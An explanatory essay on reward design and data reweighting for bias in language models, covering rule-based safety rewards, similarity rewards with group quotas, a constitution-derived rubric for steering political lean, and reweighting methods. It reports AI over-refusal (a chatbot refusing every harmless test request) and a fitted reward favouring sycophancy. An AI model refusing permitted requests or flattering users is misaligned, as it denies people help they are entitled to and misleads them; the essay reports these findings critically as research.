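*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained chatbots to decline dangerous requests without lecturing users or refusing harmless questions. Human preference data had caused problems partly because some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. The data on harmless requests also contained three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but the resulting chatbot refused every harmless request in the test set. A small, unintended imbalance in political preference data could cause similar problems.

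The rule-based method splits the developer's policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains an apology or criticises the user's morals. A grader model reads the prompt $p$ and the response $c$ and estimates the probability $\phi_i(p,c)$ that proposition $i$ is true. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c),$$

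where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness. Mu and colleagues had noticed that language models answer narrow questions more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. Even narrow questions need a capable grader, though. On 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader judged 94% of the propositions correctly and the smallest only 44%, which is worse than guessing.

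To find the weights, the researchers wrote rules that rank combinations of propositions. For a dangerous request, a short polite refusal ranks highest, a judgmental refusal lower, and a response that complies lowest. They generated four responses of varying quality to each prompt and fitted the weights by minimising a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which $c_a$ should rank above $c_b$:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\bigr).$$

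If the polite refusal has a total reward of 2.0 and the judgmental one has 1.4, the loss is 0.4. The loss is zero when the better response's reward is at least 1 higher. Each type of response needed about 20 weights, so a laptop could fit them in a few minutes.

Human evaluators who did not know which model had written each response found that the chatbot trained with these rewards avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of harmless requests. A chatbot trained on human safety data never produced unsafe content but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. The F1 scores, which combine the two measures, were 97.1 for the first chatbot and 91.7 for the second. A chatbot trained without safety data scored 95.8, which is within the margin of error of the score for the chatbot trained with rule-based rewards.

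Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. With large, evenly spaced weights, a mid-sized chatbot avoided unsafe content 98.6% of the time but answered only 87.7% of harmless requests. Fitted weights gave 94.5% and 93.7%. (These figures follow the paper's text, because its appendix table appears to swap the two column headings.) Which set of weights is better depends on how much the developer values caution relative to usefulness. A developer who balances political lean against quality faces the same kind of choice.

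Political writing is harder to grade than refusals. A grader can easily tell whether a response contains an apology, but people disagree about whether a news article is slanted. Mu and colleagues expect their method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, and warn that replacing human feedback with a grader can magnify the grader's biases.

Later work has nevertheless applied rule-based scoring well beyond refusals. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) use rubrics written for individual prompts as rewards in medicine and science. A rubric is a list of separately scored criteria, and the weighted sum of the scores is the reward. According to OpenAI, written rubrics are easier to interpret and steer than trained reward models but are only lightly calibrated to human preferences. The weights a developer chooses can therefore be wrong even though all of them are visible.

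### A reward for staying close to the original article

Wang and colleagues designed a much simpler reward to slow the drift in their retraining loop. It uses no grader model and needs only a few rules:

$$R(x,y) = \alpha_1 r_1(x,y) + \alpha_2 r_2(x,y) + r_3.$$

For news writing, $r_1$ is a fluency score between 0 and 1, based on a detector of incoherent text. The rule $r_2$ uses cosine similarity to compare the candidate with what the human journalist wrote next. The similarity is higher when the content of the two texts is more alike, and $r_2$ is +1 if it exceeds a threshold and −1 if it doesn't. The last term, $r_3$, can add other rules, such as ones about tone or format. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 3$ and generated four candidates for each opening.

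Suppose the opening comes from a left-leaning article about a border bill, the similarity threshold is 0.5, and $r_3$ is zero. These four candidates are invented:

| Candidate | Fluency ($r_1$) | Similarity | $r_2$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows families seeking asylum, well written | 0.85 | 0.66 | +1 | 0.85 + 3 = 3.85 |
| Follows the same families, clumsy and repetitive | 0.30 | 0.58 | +1 | 0.30 + 3 = 3.30 |
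| Turns to the cost of illegal immigration, well written | 0.95 | 0.44 | −1 | 0.95 − 3 = −2.05 |
| Turns to a senator's campaign, flawless | 1.00 | 0.37 | −1 | 1.00 − 3 = −2.00 |

The developer keeps the top candidate. The clumsy candidate also scores higher than both well-written ones that changed the subject. This would happen whatever the fluency scores, because a candidate that passes the similarity rule gets at least 0 + 3 = 3 and one that fails gets at most 1 − 3 = −2. Fluency therefore only affects the ranking of candidates on the same side of the similarity threshold.

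With just these two rules, any $\alpha_2$ above 0.5 would select the same texts, so the value of 3 isn't a carefully tuned balance between quality and bias. The choice of value above 0.5 matters only if the developer adds a third rule, such as a tone score. With $\alpha_2 = 3$, a tone score that varied by less than 5 points could never make up for failing the similarity rule, but with $\alpha_2 = 0.6$, one that varied by more than 0.2 points sometimes could.

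The reward sets no minimum score, so a text can be selected even if it fails the similarity rule. If each candidate has a 40% chance of passing that rule, all four candidates fail for $0.6^4$, or 13%, of the openings. The developer then keeps the most fluent of the four, which would put about 650 failing texts into a training set of 5,000. Generating more candidates for those openings seems better than dropping the openings.

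### When similarity tracks political lean

Wang and colleagues use similarity to the journalist's continuation as a proxy for political lean, which the reward doesn't measure directly. They reason that a candidate with much the same content probably keeps the article's lean too. For example, a left-leaning article about a border bill is likely to quote immigrants' advocates, and a candidate that also quotes them will tend to resemble the journalist's continuation.

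The proxy is independent of the political classifier that scores the finished model. If one classifier both selected texts and scored the model, selection would favour texts it wrongly labels left, and those mistakes would then count as an improvement in the test.

But texts with similar content can express opposite opinions. "The new arrivals will strain the town's schools" and "The new arrivals will not strain the town's schools" share nearly all their words, so many similarity measures would rate them as close. The similarity rule could therefore accept a continuation that argues against the original article, or reject one that makes a new argument for the same side. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the rule agrees with human judgments of lean. A developer could check this by having people label the lean of a few hundred candidates from both sides of the threshold.

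Error rates might also differ between the two sides. If left-leaning articles more often quoted long personal stories, which a generator can't predict, their continuations would fail more often even when they kept the political lean. Selection would then depend mostly on fluency for left-leaning openings and mostly on similarity for right-leaning ones.

The rule also needs a human continuation for comparison, and a developer who has one could train on it instead. In the retraining experiments, models trained on real continuations drifted much less. The rule would be most useful where a developer is allowed to consult the original text but not train on it. Developers can't apply it directly to ordinary chatbot queries, which have no original answer to compare with.

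Even when the proxy works perfectly, it preserves the lean of the openings. If 78% of the openings lean right, about 78% of the selected continuations will too. Wang and colleagues therefore combine the reward with quotas for the two groups.

### Group quotas

The quotas give the disadvantaged group, here the left-leaning articles whose share shrinks each round, more training texts than it has openings. Let $|X_a|$ and $|X_d|$ be the numbers of openings from the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, and $n$ the size of the training set. The January 2026 preprint prints the quotas as

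$$L_a = \tfrac{1}{4}|X_a| + |X_d|, \qquad L_d = n - L_a.$$

In the third and last round of the news experiment, 3,900 of the 5,000 openings lean right and 1,100 lean left. As printed, the formula gives the right-leaning group 975 + 1,100 = 2,075 texts and the left-leaning group the other 2,925.

The next step differs by group. For each right-leaning opening, the model writes four continuations, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This leaves 3,900 texts, from which the developer randomly selects 2,075.

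Each left-leaning opening has to supply more than one text, so the model writes more candidates for it:

$$k_d = \left\lfloor \frac{L_d}{|X_d|} \right\rfloor + 1 + k,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and $k = 4$. Here that is 2 + 1 + 4 = 7. The developer takes the best continuation of every left-leaning opening, then the second best of every one, which makes 2,200 texts. A random draw supplies the remaining 725.

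The model writes 23,300 continuations in this round, compared with 20,000 if every opening had four, so the quotas require little extra generation. But they make selection less strict for the left-leaning openings, because the developer keeps two or three of seven candidates rather than one of four. The extra texts are different endings to the same 1,100 articles, so they add less variety than new left-leaning articles would.

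It isn't certain that the quota formula is printed correctly. The preprint's condition for ending the repeated selection lacks a pair of brackets, since read literally it would require 2,925 passes through pools of seven. If the quota formula is missing brackets as well, and should be $\tfrac{1}{4}(|X_a| + |X_d|)$, the results change considerably:

| Round | Left-leaning openings | Left-leaning quota, as printed | Left-leaning quota, with brackets |
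|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 (34%) | 2,475 (49.5%) | 3,750 (75%) |
| 2 | 1,400 (28%) | 2,700 (54%) | 3,750 (75%) |
| 3 | 1,100 (22%) | 2,925 (58.5%) | 3,750 (75%) |

The printed version starts near an equal split and compensates more as left-leaning openings become rarer, which seems a more natural design than a fixed quota of three-quarters. Anyone reusing the method should check which version is correct in the code that Wang and colleagues have released, because the two could push a model in opposite directions. If a generator writes right-leaning continuations for 85% of right-leaning openings and 35% of left-leaning ones, the last round's training set would be 74% right-leaning without quotas. The printed quotas would reduce that to 56%, and the bracketed ones to 47.5%.

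Both versions end up favouring the left-leaning openings to offset a generator that drifts right, rather than aiming for equal numbers of texts from the two groups. The same quotas would create a skew with a generator that didn't drift or that drifted left. A developer who uses them should therefore measure the lean of the selected texts each round and adjust the quotas.

### Comparison with simpler selection rules

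Wang and colleagues compared their remedy with three simpler ways of selecting texts and with accumulation, all on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model.

Vanilla rejection sampling picks at random among the candidates that meet a general standard. In the news task, a candidate passes if its scores for political lean, fluency, similarity and sentiment add up to a positive number. If each score is +1 or −1, a text can fail on political lean and still pass by doing well on the other three. This baseline uses the trained political classifier, which the proposed remedy avoids.

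"Top per prompt" keeps the candidate with the highest reward for each opening. "Top overall" ranks all the candidates together and keeps the best $n$, which can reduce the smaller group's share of the training set. Suppose half of the continuations of right-leaning openings pass the similarity rule but only 40% of those of left-leaning ones do. In the last round, 7,800 right-leaning and 1,760 left-leaning candidates would pass, and the best 5,000 would be kept. If fluency didn't favour either group, left-leaning openings would supply 18% of the training set, less than their 22% share of the openings.

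On the news task, the full remedy reduced bias more than any of the alternatives, whether training continued from the previous model or restarted from the base model. One alternative, top per prompt, also keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each opening but has no quotas, so the quotas and extra candidates seem to account for much of the remedy's advantage.

This is a little surprising, because holding the share of left-leaning openings at 40% had made almost no difference to Llama-2-7B in the same loop. Quotas may need the similarity rule to work. Without selection, a model that drifts right also turns many left-leaning openings into right-leaning articles, so adding more of those openings adds little left-leaning text. If the similarity rule keeps the continuations left-leaning, the same openings add more. Wang and colleagues did not test quotas with randomly chosen continuations, which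 would have shown whether this explanation is right.

In the second task, on factual versus creative writing, the remedy came second to accumulation, and it was probably hurt by the shrinking number of creative prompts, the disadvantaged group. These started at 20% of a 2,000-example dataset and fell to zero over five rounds. If they fell by the same amount each time, only 80 were left in the fourth round. The quota as printed would then require 1,440 creative texts, or 18 responses to each prompt. In the fifth round there would be no creative prompts, and the formula for $k_d$ would divide by zero. Accumulation keeps the creative texts from earlier rounds, so it still has examples when the prompts run out.

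Similarity is also a weaker sign of quality for stories than for news, because two good stories written for the same prompt may have little in common. The reference texts for the creative task came from ChatGPT, so the rule favoured outputs that resembled another model's writing rather than a person's.

The news result is encouraging, but it is based on one small model, three rounds and a proxy that nobody has checked against human judgment. Wang and colleagues caution that badly designed rules can introduce new bias. Their method also provides no direct way to choose a political position, because its rules only compare each continuation with an existing text.

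### Turning a constitution into a rubric

*From Constitutions to Control* describes a reward with a direct setting for political lean. The researchers started with the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, a long statement of how the models should behave and why. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into rubric items, each with a definition, a scoring scale, the relevant passage and notes for the grader. They then revised the items over several passes, partly by having another model score the same responses repeatedly and looking for items with inconsistent scores.

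The finished rubric has 329 items. About 60% concern avoiding harm or being helpful, and others cover honesty, human oversight and moral judgment. The researchers wanted broad coverage because a narrow reward can have side effects. For example, if a rubric measured political argument but not accuracy, selecting outputs with a different political lean could also select outputs with more errors, and the developer's scores would not reflect those errors.

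Each item measures a single behaviour in a single direction. An early version had one item for political balance. The researchers replaced it with two items, one measuring how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and the other how fully it develops right-leaning ones. Two scores can distinguish a response that argues both sides thoroughly from one that argues neither, which a single balance score can't do, and they let the developer change the weight on each side.

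Many items rarely applied to the test prompts, so the researchers reduced the rubric to 89 active items. They kept an item if its scores varied enough in at least one of their four experiments. The threshold was about the variation of a yes-or-no item that applies to one response in ten. They also kept every item they planned to adjust.

Next they needed starting weights. The model being trained, which was Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B or GPT-OSS 20B, read the full constitution and picked the best response from a pool. The researchers removed that response and had the model choose again until it had ranked the whole pool. The same model scored every response on the 89 items. The reward is the weighted sum $r_\beta(x,y) = \beta^{\mathsf T}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ holds the 89 scores and $\beta$ their weights. For a ranking $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_m$ from best to worst, the fitted model assigns the probability

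$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} \frac{e^{r_\beta(x,y_j)}}{\sum_{l \ge j} e^{r_\beta(x,y_l)}}.$$

Each factor is the chance of picking the next response from those remaining, and has the same form as the choice rule in the theory of retraining loops. If three responses have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is 0.51 × 0.62, or about 32%. The fitting procedure finds the weights that maximize the probability of the observed rankings, about 800 for each model.

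These weights show what the model rewarded, which need not match the constitution. The weights fitted to Gemma's rankings included a positive one for sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. An ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference without it being obvious from the parameters, but in the rubric it appeared as one number with the wrong sign, which the researchers could change. They also fitted a version in which good behaviours could not have negative weights and bad behaviours could not have positive ones, and it gave similar results. The two political items had no such restriction because, under the constitution's principles, arguing for either side is not a fault.

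### Steering political lean

To change the lean, the researchers raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount:

$$r' = r_0 + \frac{\beta_{\text{lean}}}{2}\,\sigma_{\text{pol}}\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{left}}).$$

Here $r_0$ is the original reward, and $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{left}}$ are the scores for the two kinds of argument. $\sigma_{\text{pol}}$ is the standard deviation of the original reward across the political candidates. Scaling by it makes values of $\beta_{\text{lean}}$ comparable across models, so that at $\beta_{\text{lean}} = 1$, one extra point on the conservative-argument score raises the reward by half a standard deviation.

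In this invented pool, $\sigma_{\text{pol}}$ is 2:

| Response | $g_{\text{left}}$ | $g_{\text{right}}$ | Reward at $\beta_{\text{lean}} = 0$ | At 0.5 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly liberal argument | 3 | 1 | **6.0** | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Both sides equally | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | **5.5** | 5.5 |
| Mostly conservative argument | 1 | 3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | **6.0** |

The developer keeps the response with the bold score. A small adjustment selects the balanced response, and a larger one selects a response that leans the other way. The adjustment needed to change the selection varies by question because it depends on how close the original rewards are. With the same adjustment, the developer may therefore keep a liberal response on taxes and a conservative one on policing, even if the average lean is zero.

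The adjustment depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it treats a response that develops both sides fully the same as one that makes no political argument. A developer who wants both sides represented could instead reward the lower of the two scores, which rises only when the response develops the weaker side more fully. The rubric's separate items make this possible, but the researchers did not try it.

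The test of the adjustment used 2,000 questions that GPT-5.6 had written about 25 areas of US politics. About a third were framed from the left, a third from the right and a third neutrally. Typical questions ask what the model thinks about stricter gun control, or about protecting gun rights. Each model trained on 1,000 questions from 18 of the areas. The other seven, including abortion, guns, climate, race and religion, appeared only in the final test.

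To get varied pools, the researchers instructed the generator how strongly to argue each side. For example, one instruction called for a brief argument for the left and a well-developed one for the right. They removed these instructions before training so that a model would learn to answer the plain question in the selected way. The pools stayed the same at every setting of $\beta_{\text{lean}}$, and only the choice of response changed. This makes it easier to attribute differences between the trained models to selection.

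Each model was fine-tuned on the 1,000 political responses, 1,000 responses to harmful requests, and 500 general examples meant to preserve its ability to follow instructions. A judge model then estimated whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each new answer better, on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative).

Raising $\beta_{\text{lean}}$ moved all three models' answers in the conservative direction, including on the seven areas left out of training. The adjusted models covered a range of political lean similar to that of the existing open and commercial comparison models, and the ranges for Gemma and Qwen extended at least as far at both ends. Choosing between prewritten answers to 1,000 questions could therefore produce differences in political lean as large as those between companies' models.

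The transfer to new topics suggests that the models learned a general left–right direction rather than a list of positions. But the test covers only American politics, and nearly all its questions ask for the model's opinion, so it has the same weakness as a questionnaire. The judge's estimate of which audience would prefer an answer also doesn't measure the answer's accuracy or fairness.

### Side effects

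Changing the political weights had little effect on how harmful the models' answers were. But when the researchers increased the reward for helpfulness, some models became more liberal, especially versions of Gemma that they had pushed strongly in the conservative direction. Developers should therefore measure political lean again after adjusting any weight, even one with no obvious connection to politics.

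General ability stayed broadly stable. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, varied little between settings. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Gemma generally scored higher than before training, while Qwen and GPT-OSS scored lower. These differences may come more from the fine-tuning itself than from the political weights.

The capability tests used only 200 questions each, so a score near 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The tests can therefore rule out a collapse in capability but not a modest loss. The researchers also trained only one model per setting, so their error bars reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs.

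Continuing to optimise against the rubric could cause larger side effects. In these experiments, the candidate responses were fixed before training. In reinforcement learning, the model would write new responses throughout, and training could reward any phrasing that raises a rubric score without improving the answer. The researchers leave open how well their method would work in that setting. A related risk is that selection can change behaviours the rubric does not cover without affecting the reward.

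### Adding lean with the same control

The formula works equally well in both directions. The researchers tested values of $\beta_{\text{lean}}$ from −3 to 3, and extreme settings that select for political argument first and use the rest of the reward only to break ties. A developer can train a partisan model instead of a neutral one by changing only one number, using the same questions, candidates and training procedure. They have released their code, data and all 445 fine-tuned adapters, which are small sets of additional parameters that modify a base model.

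An explicit weight is easier to audit than a preference hidden in a reward model, but an auditor can't infer the developer's aim from the weight alone. The trained models' answers leaned liberal at $\beta_{\text{lean}} = 0$, so keeping the weight at zero preserved a lean that a positive value could reduce. The same positive value would strengthen the lean of a model that already leaned conservative. To tell a correction from a new bias, an auditor would also need the lean measured before and after the adjustment.

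## Reweighting groups and mixing selection criteria

If the selected texts include too few from one political side or group, a developer can correct this by giving those texts more weight. The developer can also alternate between scorers with different preferences, so that no single preference determines which texts are kept.

### Loss weights and resampling

Weighting the loss of each of the 96 right-leaning texts in the immigration example by 9.4 has the same average effect as sampling it 9.4 times as often, because training moves the model along the gradient $g_i$ of each text's loss. If the developer samples text $i$ with probability proportional to its weight $w_i$, the average step is

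$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,g_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

which is also the gradient of the weighted loss.

Single steps can be very different. A batch of 32 texts drawn uniformly at random from the 1,000 contains about three right-leaning ones on average, but 4% of batches contain none. A batch with six gets 68% of its training signal from them. Resampling puts about 16 texts from each side into every batch, which makes training steadier. Many training programs also cap the size of a step, which can weaken the correction if the cap mostly cuts the large steps that come from heavily weighted texts.

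With resampling, the model trains on the same 96 texts repeatedly and may start to memorise them. It also learns less from each repeat than from the one before, because it already predicts the text better.

Differences in text length can undo either method. Training code often averages the loss over tokens, so a long text counts more than a short one. If two groups have equal total weight but one group's texts are half as long, that group supplies only a third of the training signal. The news excerpts in the retraining experiments were all cut to the same length, but biographies vary in length, so the developer should total the weighted tokens for each group as well as the weighted texts.

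### The independence weight

Suppose a developer has 1,000 synthetic biographies, half of women and half of men, in which 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are engineers. The developer wants gender and profession to be independent, one of the fairness criteria described earlier. The standard weight for a biography of group $a$ and profession $y$ is

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}.$$

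The weight for each combination of gender and profession is the share it would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Holistic AI, an AI governance company, credits this method in its documentation to Kamiran and Calders, who designed it for classifiers.

| Biographies | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 400 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 250 |
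| Male nurses | 100 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Female engineers | 100 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Male engineers | 400 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 250 |

The weights still add up to 1,000, but the data now carries less information. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}562.5} = 640.$$

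An average over these weighted biographies is about as uncertain as an average over 640 equally weighted ones. A stronger skew reduces this effective sample size much further. With 490 biographies in each common combination and 10 in each rare one, the rare ones need a weight of 25 and the effective sample size falls to 78. In the immigration example, the weight of 9.4 reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 texts to 347. If a combination is missing, weighting can't add it, so the developer has to generate new texts.

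The independence weight does not change the totals for each group and each profession. If women were 30% of the biographies before weighting, they are still 30% afterwards. A developer who also wants equal representation can replace the numerator with a target share, such as 0.25 for each combination.

### What the weights leave unchanged

Every biography of a female nurse gets the same weight, so the weights can't change how those biographies describe women. If 60% of the female nurses and only 20% of the male nurses are called "caring", the same is true after weighting. Male and female nurses now have equal total weight in the data, but a model trained on it still learns to describe them differently.

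Weighting can even strengthen patterns the developer never meant to change. Suppose 60 of the 100 male nurses served in the army, compared with 40 of the 400 female nurses. Before weighting, 20% of all nurses are veterans. Afterwards, the figure is (60 × 2.5 + 40 × 0.625) / 500, or 35%.

Two refinements try to control such side effects. *FairWASP* (2023) notes that many weighting methods meet a fairness constraint without any guarantee of how far they alter the data, and it chooses weights by minimising a distance between distributions. Liang, Hsieh and Lee let the weights also depend on non-sensitive attributes, so two male nurses can have different weights. Both methods were designed for classification datasets. To apply either to free text, a developer would first have to decide which attributes to extract, and neither method could rewrite the text itself.

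The developer can go further and change the texts themselves, by copying each biography, swapping the gender, and training on both versions, so that men and women in the same profession get the same wording. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues tested a related idea on prompts in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025). They started with 50 prompts, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities, and had Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, write five new instructions from each one. They repeated this twice, each time on the newest instructions, which gave 6,250 in the last generation. In one version, they paired each gendered prompt with its opposite, such as "male nurse" or "female engineer".

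They then trained logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict each instruction's gender association. Their bias score is the difference between the predicted probabilities of male and female. It averaged 0.207 with no remedy and 0.018 with swapping. Adding the same number of neutral instructions gave 0.219, so the benefit of swapping did not come from having more data. Removing strongly stereotyped instructions gave an average of 0.192 but doubled the score in one of the three settings.

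The score is doubtful, which makes the large reduction from swapping hard to interpret. Without a remedy, the score was highest (0.424) when the starting prompts were the least stereotyped and lowest (0.057) when they were the most stereotyped, the opposite of what a measure of stereotyping should show. Swapping also balances the numbers of male and female examples, which could bring the two probabilities together whatever the texts contain. Nobody retrained Gemma on the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model would become fairer.

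### Sampling for representation

The best-known study of sampling as a remedy in a retraining loop is *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024), which used images. The researchers built chains of models, with each classifier trained on its predecessor's labels and, in some chains, each image generator trained on its predecessor's pictures. They used two datasets of digits, artificially coloured to mark the groups, and two of face photographs.

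Their remedy, STAR, fills each training batch by quota. To make a batch of $b$ images, it draws a pool of $b + r$, where $r$ is the number of extra images. It sorts the pool by label and group, takes an equal number from each combination as far as the pool allows, and fills any remaining places at random.

In the biographies example, a batch of 80 and a budget of 25% would give a pool of 100, containing 40 female nurses, 10 male nurses, 10 female engineers and 40 male engineers. Each combination has a quota of 20. STAR takes 20 from each of the two larger groups and all 10 from each of the two smaller ones, then fills the last 20 places from the leftover female nurses and male engineers. Male nurses rise from 10% of the pool to 12.5% of the batch. Filling all the quotas at once would require a pool of about 200. But if each new generator reproduces the mix of the previous batch, the next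 pool starts with 12.5% male nurses, and the four groups' shares become equal after five rounds.

Wyllie and colleagues used a budget of 25% for three of their datasets and 33% for the other. Without a remedy, the classifier chains' accuracy on the coloured digits fell by 10–15% over 40 generations. On the harder digit set, the gap between groups in how often they received the favourable label grew by about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. STAR reduced this gap on both digit sets and on CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs. When the generators were also retrained on CelebA images, the minority group disappeared from their output. Applying STAR to the generators slowed this loss but did not make the groups equal.

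STAR did not make the classifiers fairer on FairFace, the other set of faces. The first generator produced too few faces from six of the seven racial groups, so the pools rarely contained enough images to fill their quotas. This is another case of the missing-combination problem, and a larger budget would help only if the generator could produce those faces at all.

Wyllie and colleagues warn that the remedy can also harm the groups it protects, because a loop that selects minority examples more often exposes them to more rounds of mislabelling and degradation. On one digit dataset, the gap between groups in favourable labels kept shrinking, but the gap in error rates began to grow after the fifteenth generation. Error rates are measured against the original labels, which favoured one group, so a model that assigns favourable labels more evenly will disagree with those labels more often.

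Later work has moved to text but has not settled whether reweighting works there. Wang and colleagues added group quotas, which closely resemble STAR, to their news-writing loop and got promising results on one small language model. Proskurina and colleagues found that their retraining loops widened the gender gap. They had balanced their biographies by profession but not by gender within each profession. They tested no remedy, but independence weights for the 56 combinations of gender and profession would be a natural one to try on the same data.

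Much of the evidence for reweighting comes from classifiers. *FairSelect* (2026), a comparison of fairness methods, evaluates reweighting on simulated clinical data in which the outcome depends on a patient's group. A classifier outputs one of a few labels, so balancing the labels addresses most of its possible errors, but a language model can get a person's profession right and still write a stereotyped biography.

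### Worst-group training

Fixed weights require the developer to decide in advance how much each group should count. Worst-group training sets the weights from the model's own performance. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

The developer measures each group's loss during training, multiplies its weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2.0 and 2.5. With $\eta = 1$, the second group's weight rises to 62%, then to 73% at the next update if the losses are unchanged. The weights stop moving as the model improves on that group.

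This works well if a high loss means that the model performs badly on the group. With text, a high loss may only mean that the group's writing is harder to predict. Personal stories have a higher loss than wire reports however good the model is, so a group with many personal stories could keep gaining weight. Subtracting the loss of a strong reference model on the same texts would remove much of this effect. Even then, the method targets disparate bias, and a model can predict left-leaning and right-leaning articles equally well but still lean right when it writes its own.

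Wyllie and colleagues discuss a version of reweighting by Hashimoto and colleagues for cases where the developer doesn't know which group each person belongs to. It protects whoever has the highest loss. Wyllie and colleagues object that these people may not be the minority that has suffered discrimination, and use quotas instead. In synthetic data, the texts with the highest loss may be garbled, so a developer should filter out defective texts first to keep training from concentrating on them.

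### Weighting by quality or closeness to real data

Weights can also reflect how good or realistic each text is. In *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024) had language models write labelled examples for training text classifiers. On two of three benchmarks, classifiers trained on more than 3,000 synthetic examples did worse than those trained on 200 to 400 real ones.

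To fix this, they train one small model on the real examples and another on the synthetic ones. Each model estimates how likely label $y$ is for text $x$, and the weight is the ratio

$$w(x,y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)},$$

where $P$ comes from the real data and $Q$ from the synthetic data. Suppose the generator wrote "Profits fell, but by less than analysts had feared" and labelled it as good news. If the real-data model gives that label a probability of 0.6 and the synthetic-data model gives it 0.3, the weight is 2. A routine announcement labelled as good news might have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, for a weight of 0.125. The weight is therefore high for labels that fit the real data but are unusual in the synthetic data.

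The ratio works because the generator produces label $y$ with probability $Q(y \mid x)$, so multiplying the loss by $P/Q$ cancels $Q$ and leaves the average loss under the real labels. Kuo and colleagues also propose a version that needs less computation. It replaces $Q$ with the current prediction of the classifier being trained, so the weights change at every step. Their weighted classifiers did better than those trained with equal weights, and sometimes better than the much larger model that generated the data.

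The method corrects the labels but not the choice of texts. Kuo and colleagues assume that the generator's texts already resemble real ones. If a generator wrote too many articles with left-leaning openings, the weights would not correct that imbalance. The weights also reproduce any slant in the few hundred real examples.

Their evidence comes entirely from classifiers about the size of BERT, an early language model. The ratio is much harder to use when $y$ is a whole article, because an article's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences multiply. If the two models differ by 2% per token, the weight of a 256-token text is $1.02^{256}$, or about 159. A few texts would then dominate training, and the effective sample size would fall sharply. Capping the weights or averaging over tokens avoids this, but the weighted data then no longer matches the real data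 exactly.

Quality weights carry a simpler risk. If left-leaning texts have an average quality weight of 1.2 and right-leaning ones 1.0, a set with equal numbers becomes 54.5% left-leaning. The developer can keep the quality weights and still fix the group shares by using

$$w_i = \frac{\text{target share of } g}{\text{actual share of } g}\cdot\frac{u_i}{\bar{u}_g},$$

where $u_i$ is the quality weight of text $i$ and $\bar{u}_g$ is the average for its group $g$. Good texts then count more than bad ones from the same side, but a higher average score doesn't earn a side a larger share. The formula assumes that the difference in average quality comes from the scorer. If one side's texts really are worse, it gives weak texts more influence than they would otherwise have.

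### Alternating between scorers

Repeated selection with one reward eventually leaves only the texts with the highest reward. Falahati and colleagues study what happens if the developer uses two rewards instead. For each choice from a pool, the developer uses reward 1 with probability $q$ and reward 2 otherwise. With large pools and perfect retraining, each round multiplies the share of text $x$ by

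$$q\,\frac{v_1(x)}{\bar{v}_1} + (1-q)\,\frac{v_2(x)}{\bar{v}_2},$$

where $v_i(x) = e^{r_i(x)}$ is the text's selection weight under reward $i$ and $\bar{v}_i$ is the current average of that weight over the model's output.

Suppose reward 1 favours left-leaning articles and reward 2 favours right-leaning ones. Neither scorer is perfectly partisan, so each sometimes selects an article from the other side. Falahati and colleagues call this leakage. If a right-leaning article has at most a fifth of a left-leaning article's chance of selection under reward 1, the leakage $\kappa_1$ is 0.2. The leakage $\kappa_2$ is the equivalent figure for left-leaning articles under reward 2. If the left-leaning share settles at a value $a$ between 0 and 1, they prove that

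$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1}\right\} \le a \le \min\left\{1,\ \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}\right\}.$$

With $q = 0.5$ and leakage of 0.2 on both sides, the lower limit is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and the upper limit is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. As leakage approaches zero, both limits approach $q$.

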